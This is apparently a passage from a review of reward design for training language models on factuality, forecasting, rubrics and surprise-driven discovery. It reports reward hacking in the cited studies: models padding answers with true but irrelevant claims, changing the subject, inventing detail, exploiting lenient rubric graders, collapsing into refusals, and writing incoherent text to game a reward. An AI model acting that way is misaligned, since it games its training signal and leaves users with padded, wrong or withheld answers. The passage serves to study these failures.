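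Ye and colleagues trained a different model, GLM-4.5-Air, which also had to search for its own evidence. They used 1,028 events from Polymarket and had the model forecast most of them on several dates. Its Brier score on later events fell from 0.731 to 0.626, where lower is better. This version of the score adds up the errors over all possible answers, so it runs from 0 to 2. Training on only one date per event brought the score down to 0.668. Given the same articles, the trained model still scored about 0.06 better than the untrained one, while the better articles it found improved the score by only 0.01 to 0.02. Most of the improvement therefore came from getting better at turning evidence into probabilities.

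The market price was still a better forecast than the model's. By the log ratio, the model was 1.05 bits per forecast behind the market before training and 0.58 bits behind after. Training on a proper score improves how a model uses the information it has, which may be less than the traders have.

Results can also depend on the test. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter forecaster on questions where the model has to name the answer itself, and report that it matched much larger commercial models. When Ye and colleagues applied this method to GLM-4.5-Air, its Brier score improved from 0.612 to 0.583 on one benchmark but worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on the other. They suggest that the model had learned to forecast from articles it was given, since it made only 8 searches and other tool calls per forecast,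 down from 12 before training.

### Precision, detail and relevance

For long answers, the most informative experiment comes from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, using a faster version of VeriScore to count the *T* claims in each answer and the *F* claims that web searches supported. Their reward has three parts:

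*F*/(*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *F*) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0).

The first part is close to factual precision, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards overall quality and relevance. The weights λ and μ set how much the last two count.

They added those two parts because rewarding precision can lead to reward hacking, where the model raises its score without doing what the developer wanted. One way it can do this is by writing less. When they fine-tuned the model on the most precise of ten answers to each question, its precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the average number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. The model can also change the subject. In an early run, it answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying that he was an immigration attorney and then listing facts about immigration law.

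Chen and colleagues then trained versions with different weights. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the new answer to the original model's:

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
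| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more detail (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model in the third row has the best precision and the worst win rate. Its answers contained more general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. It would look like the best model by the measures that most factuality tests report. Adding the relevance judge to the plain precision reward lowered precision by only 1.6 points and raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4%. Chen and colleagues chose that version, which gives detail no separate weight, as their main model. With a heavy weight on detail, the win rate fell below 50% again, even with the judge.

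Rewarding precision alone didn't lower the number of supported claims in this table. The extra 1 in *T* + 1 may be part of the reason, since a response with a single true claim scores only 1/2, while one with thirty true claims scores 30/31.

No part of this reward depends on a claim's surprisal. Take an answer with 29 supported claims out of 40, roughly the main model's average. Adding a claim with probability *p* of being supported raises the first part, on average, when

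(29 + *p*)/42 > 29/41, or *p* > 0.71.

The vague and middling claims about the footballer pass this test, and the vague one adds more. With λ at 0.1 and natural logarithms, the threshold falls to about 0.62, which fits the rise in unsupported claims in the last row. Only the relevance judge, therefore, discourages platitudes. Its effect is fairly strong, because an answer the judge no longer preferred would need 22 more true claims to make up the 0.1. But a judge that compares whole answers may not penalise a few obvious sentences in a good one.

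*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* tried to reproduce the method with a tenth as many training steps and had less success. Precision on biographies rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, and the number of supported claims fell. True but irrelevant claims appeared in 36% of the biographies, and the reward rose with their number. This confirms that the reward favors filler. It doesn't show that training increased the filler, because the other methods that produced long answers had it in up to 46% of their biographies. The short run is also weak evidence of what the full training would do.

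### When the reward exceeds what the model knows

Rewards that favour detail can teach a model to invent it. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) showed this in *FLAME* with biographies written by a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained the model to prefer biographies written by a copy of itself that could look things up. Those biographies were more accurate than the model's own, but training on them lowered the model's factual precision from 39.1% to 23.5% and raised its errors from 22 to 35 per biography. Training it to prefer the most accurate of its own biographies raised precision to 41.6%.

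The model had apparently learned to write detailed claims without learning the facts behind them. The same could happen with a reward based on surprisal, because the claims with the highest surprisal are often about things the model has learned least about. Penalties for errors, or a check on the model's confidence, would matter more in training than in evaluation.

Rewards that favour caution fail in the opposite direction. KnowRL, another method in the reproduction study, gives 2 points for a right answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Answering has the higher expected reward when 2*p* − (1 − *p*) > 1, which means above 67% confidence. Without preliminary fine-tuning, training collapsed into refusals. *TruthRL* (2025) describes a similar collapse when a crude rule-based checker replaced a language model as the grader. Such a checker probably rejects right answers that are worded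 unexpectedly, which makes answering seem riskier than it is.

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a term that gives a reward only if the evidence supports every claim in a long answer. That term alone favours one safe sentence, as does Kalai and colleagues' all-or-nothing rule for biographies. Other designs balance accuracy with coverage. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines the truthfulness of the claims with the share of a factual checklist that the answer covers. The checklist is based on facts that the original model could already express. This should reduce the problem that Lin and colleagues found, because the model gets no extra reward for going beyond those facts.

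### Training on checklists

Checklists like GAMUT's, or rubrics, can reward importance directly, but they are easy to exploit if they mostly list things to include. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. They found two separate problems.

With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the reward rose sharply during training, but scores from a panel of three stronger models improved much less. For medical questions, the share of newly earned credit that all three rejected climbed from 39% to 65%. With a better grader, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. A typical mistake by GPT-4o-mini was giving credit for a two-part requirement when the answer met only one part.

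The second problem remained even with the better grader. When the panel compared answers using the rubrics, it preferred the trained model's medical answers for 85.8% of the prompts. When the same three models judged without the rubrics, they preferred the original model for 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the average changes were:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
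| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, items that reward an answer for containing something made up 90.2% of the weight, and items that require correctness or forbid something made up only 8.6%. Training raised the model's pass rate on the first kind from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its pass rate on the second kind fell slightly. The answers also grew longer and contained more false claims.

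These results are correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues say, because they didn't train on rubrics with a different balance. The explanation is still plausible. Importance weights stop a model from earning credit for irrelevant facts, but an answer can include every important fact and still add errors. GAMUT's extra penalty for contradictions should help, but only with errors that contradict an item on the list.

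### Paying for surprise in automated discovery

*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) uses surprise as a reward for choosing what to investigate, not for training the model's parameters. The system proposes hypotheses about a dataset and tests them by running code. Before each test, it prompts a language model many times to judge whether the hypothesis is true, and uses the share of "true" answers as the prior. It repeats this after showing the model the results. A hypothesis counts as surprising if the model's average belief crosses 50% in either direction, and the system then searches more in areas that have produced surprises.

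This avoids the main flaw of surprisal without a penalty. The system earns credit only when a test reverses the model's belief, not for asserting something unlikely, and refuting a popular belief counts as much as confirming an unpopular one. If the model's beliefs are calibrated and the tests are decisive, the probability that a hypothesis with prior *q* produces a surprise is the smaller of *q* and 1 − *q*. The best hypotheses to test therefore have priors near 50%, and platitudes and wild guesses both earn almost nothing on average.

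Across 21 datasets, the system found 5% to 29% more surprising results than other search methods did with the same number of tests. In a study of more than 500 hypotheses, 67% of the results that were surprising relative to the model's prior also surprised experts in the field, so that prior was a usable but imperfect substitute for the experts' own.

The prior also went out of date during the search. Once a test has shown that richer families in a dataset have fewer children, a similar result for better-educated families is less surprising, but the system kept using the model's original beliefs. In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) gave the model its most relevant earlier findings before asking for the prior, which reduced the number of surprises by about 37%. Taking earlier claims into account also prevents double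 counting when a biography mentions both a Nobel Prize and a Nobel lecture.

Correcting the reward alone didn't help the system find more results that were still surprising under the updated prior. The search kept proposing similar hypotheses, and a better reward can't favour an idea that the system never tries. When the researchers also filtered out hypotheses whose likelihood earlier findings had already changed, and favoured those unlike any already tested, the number of these surprising results rose by 31%. Training has the same limit, since GRPO can only favour answers that the model happens to write.

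Surprise is less useful as a reward when nothing checks the output. Some methods encourage a model to explore by rewarding unusual sequences of words, but *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that a model can increase this reward by writing incoherent text.

### The reward that nobody seems to have tried

No published training run appears to use a reward like Core's, which removes platitudes and repeated claims before measuring precision. InFact rewards more informative short answers, but it measures informativeness by an answer's place in a prepared list, not by its surprisal. The reproduction study leaves to future work even the simpler idea of rewarding only claims that are both supported and relevant. So nobody knows how well Core's filter would work on a model trained to get past it.

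Since Core counts every surviving claim equally, training would favour the claims most likely to be true. If the filter removed claims with priors above 90%, the vague claim about the footballer would score nothing, and the middling one would outscore the specific one. A claim with a prior of 85% and a 99% chance of being true would outscore them both. Training would probably replace "he is a person" with "he has been injured", unless the developer also rewarded relevance or gave less credit to claims with priors just below the cut-off.

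Chen and colleagues have released their training code, so another group could test this by adding Core's filter to Chen's reward and training a second copy of the model. The comparison should use human readers as well as automatic scores, because a model that learned to get past the filter would also do well on any score that used it.
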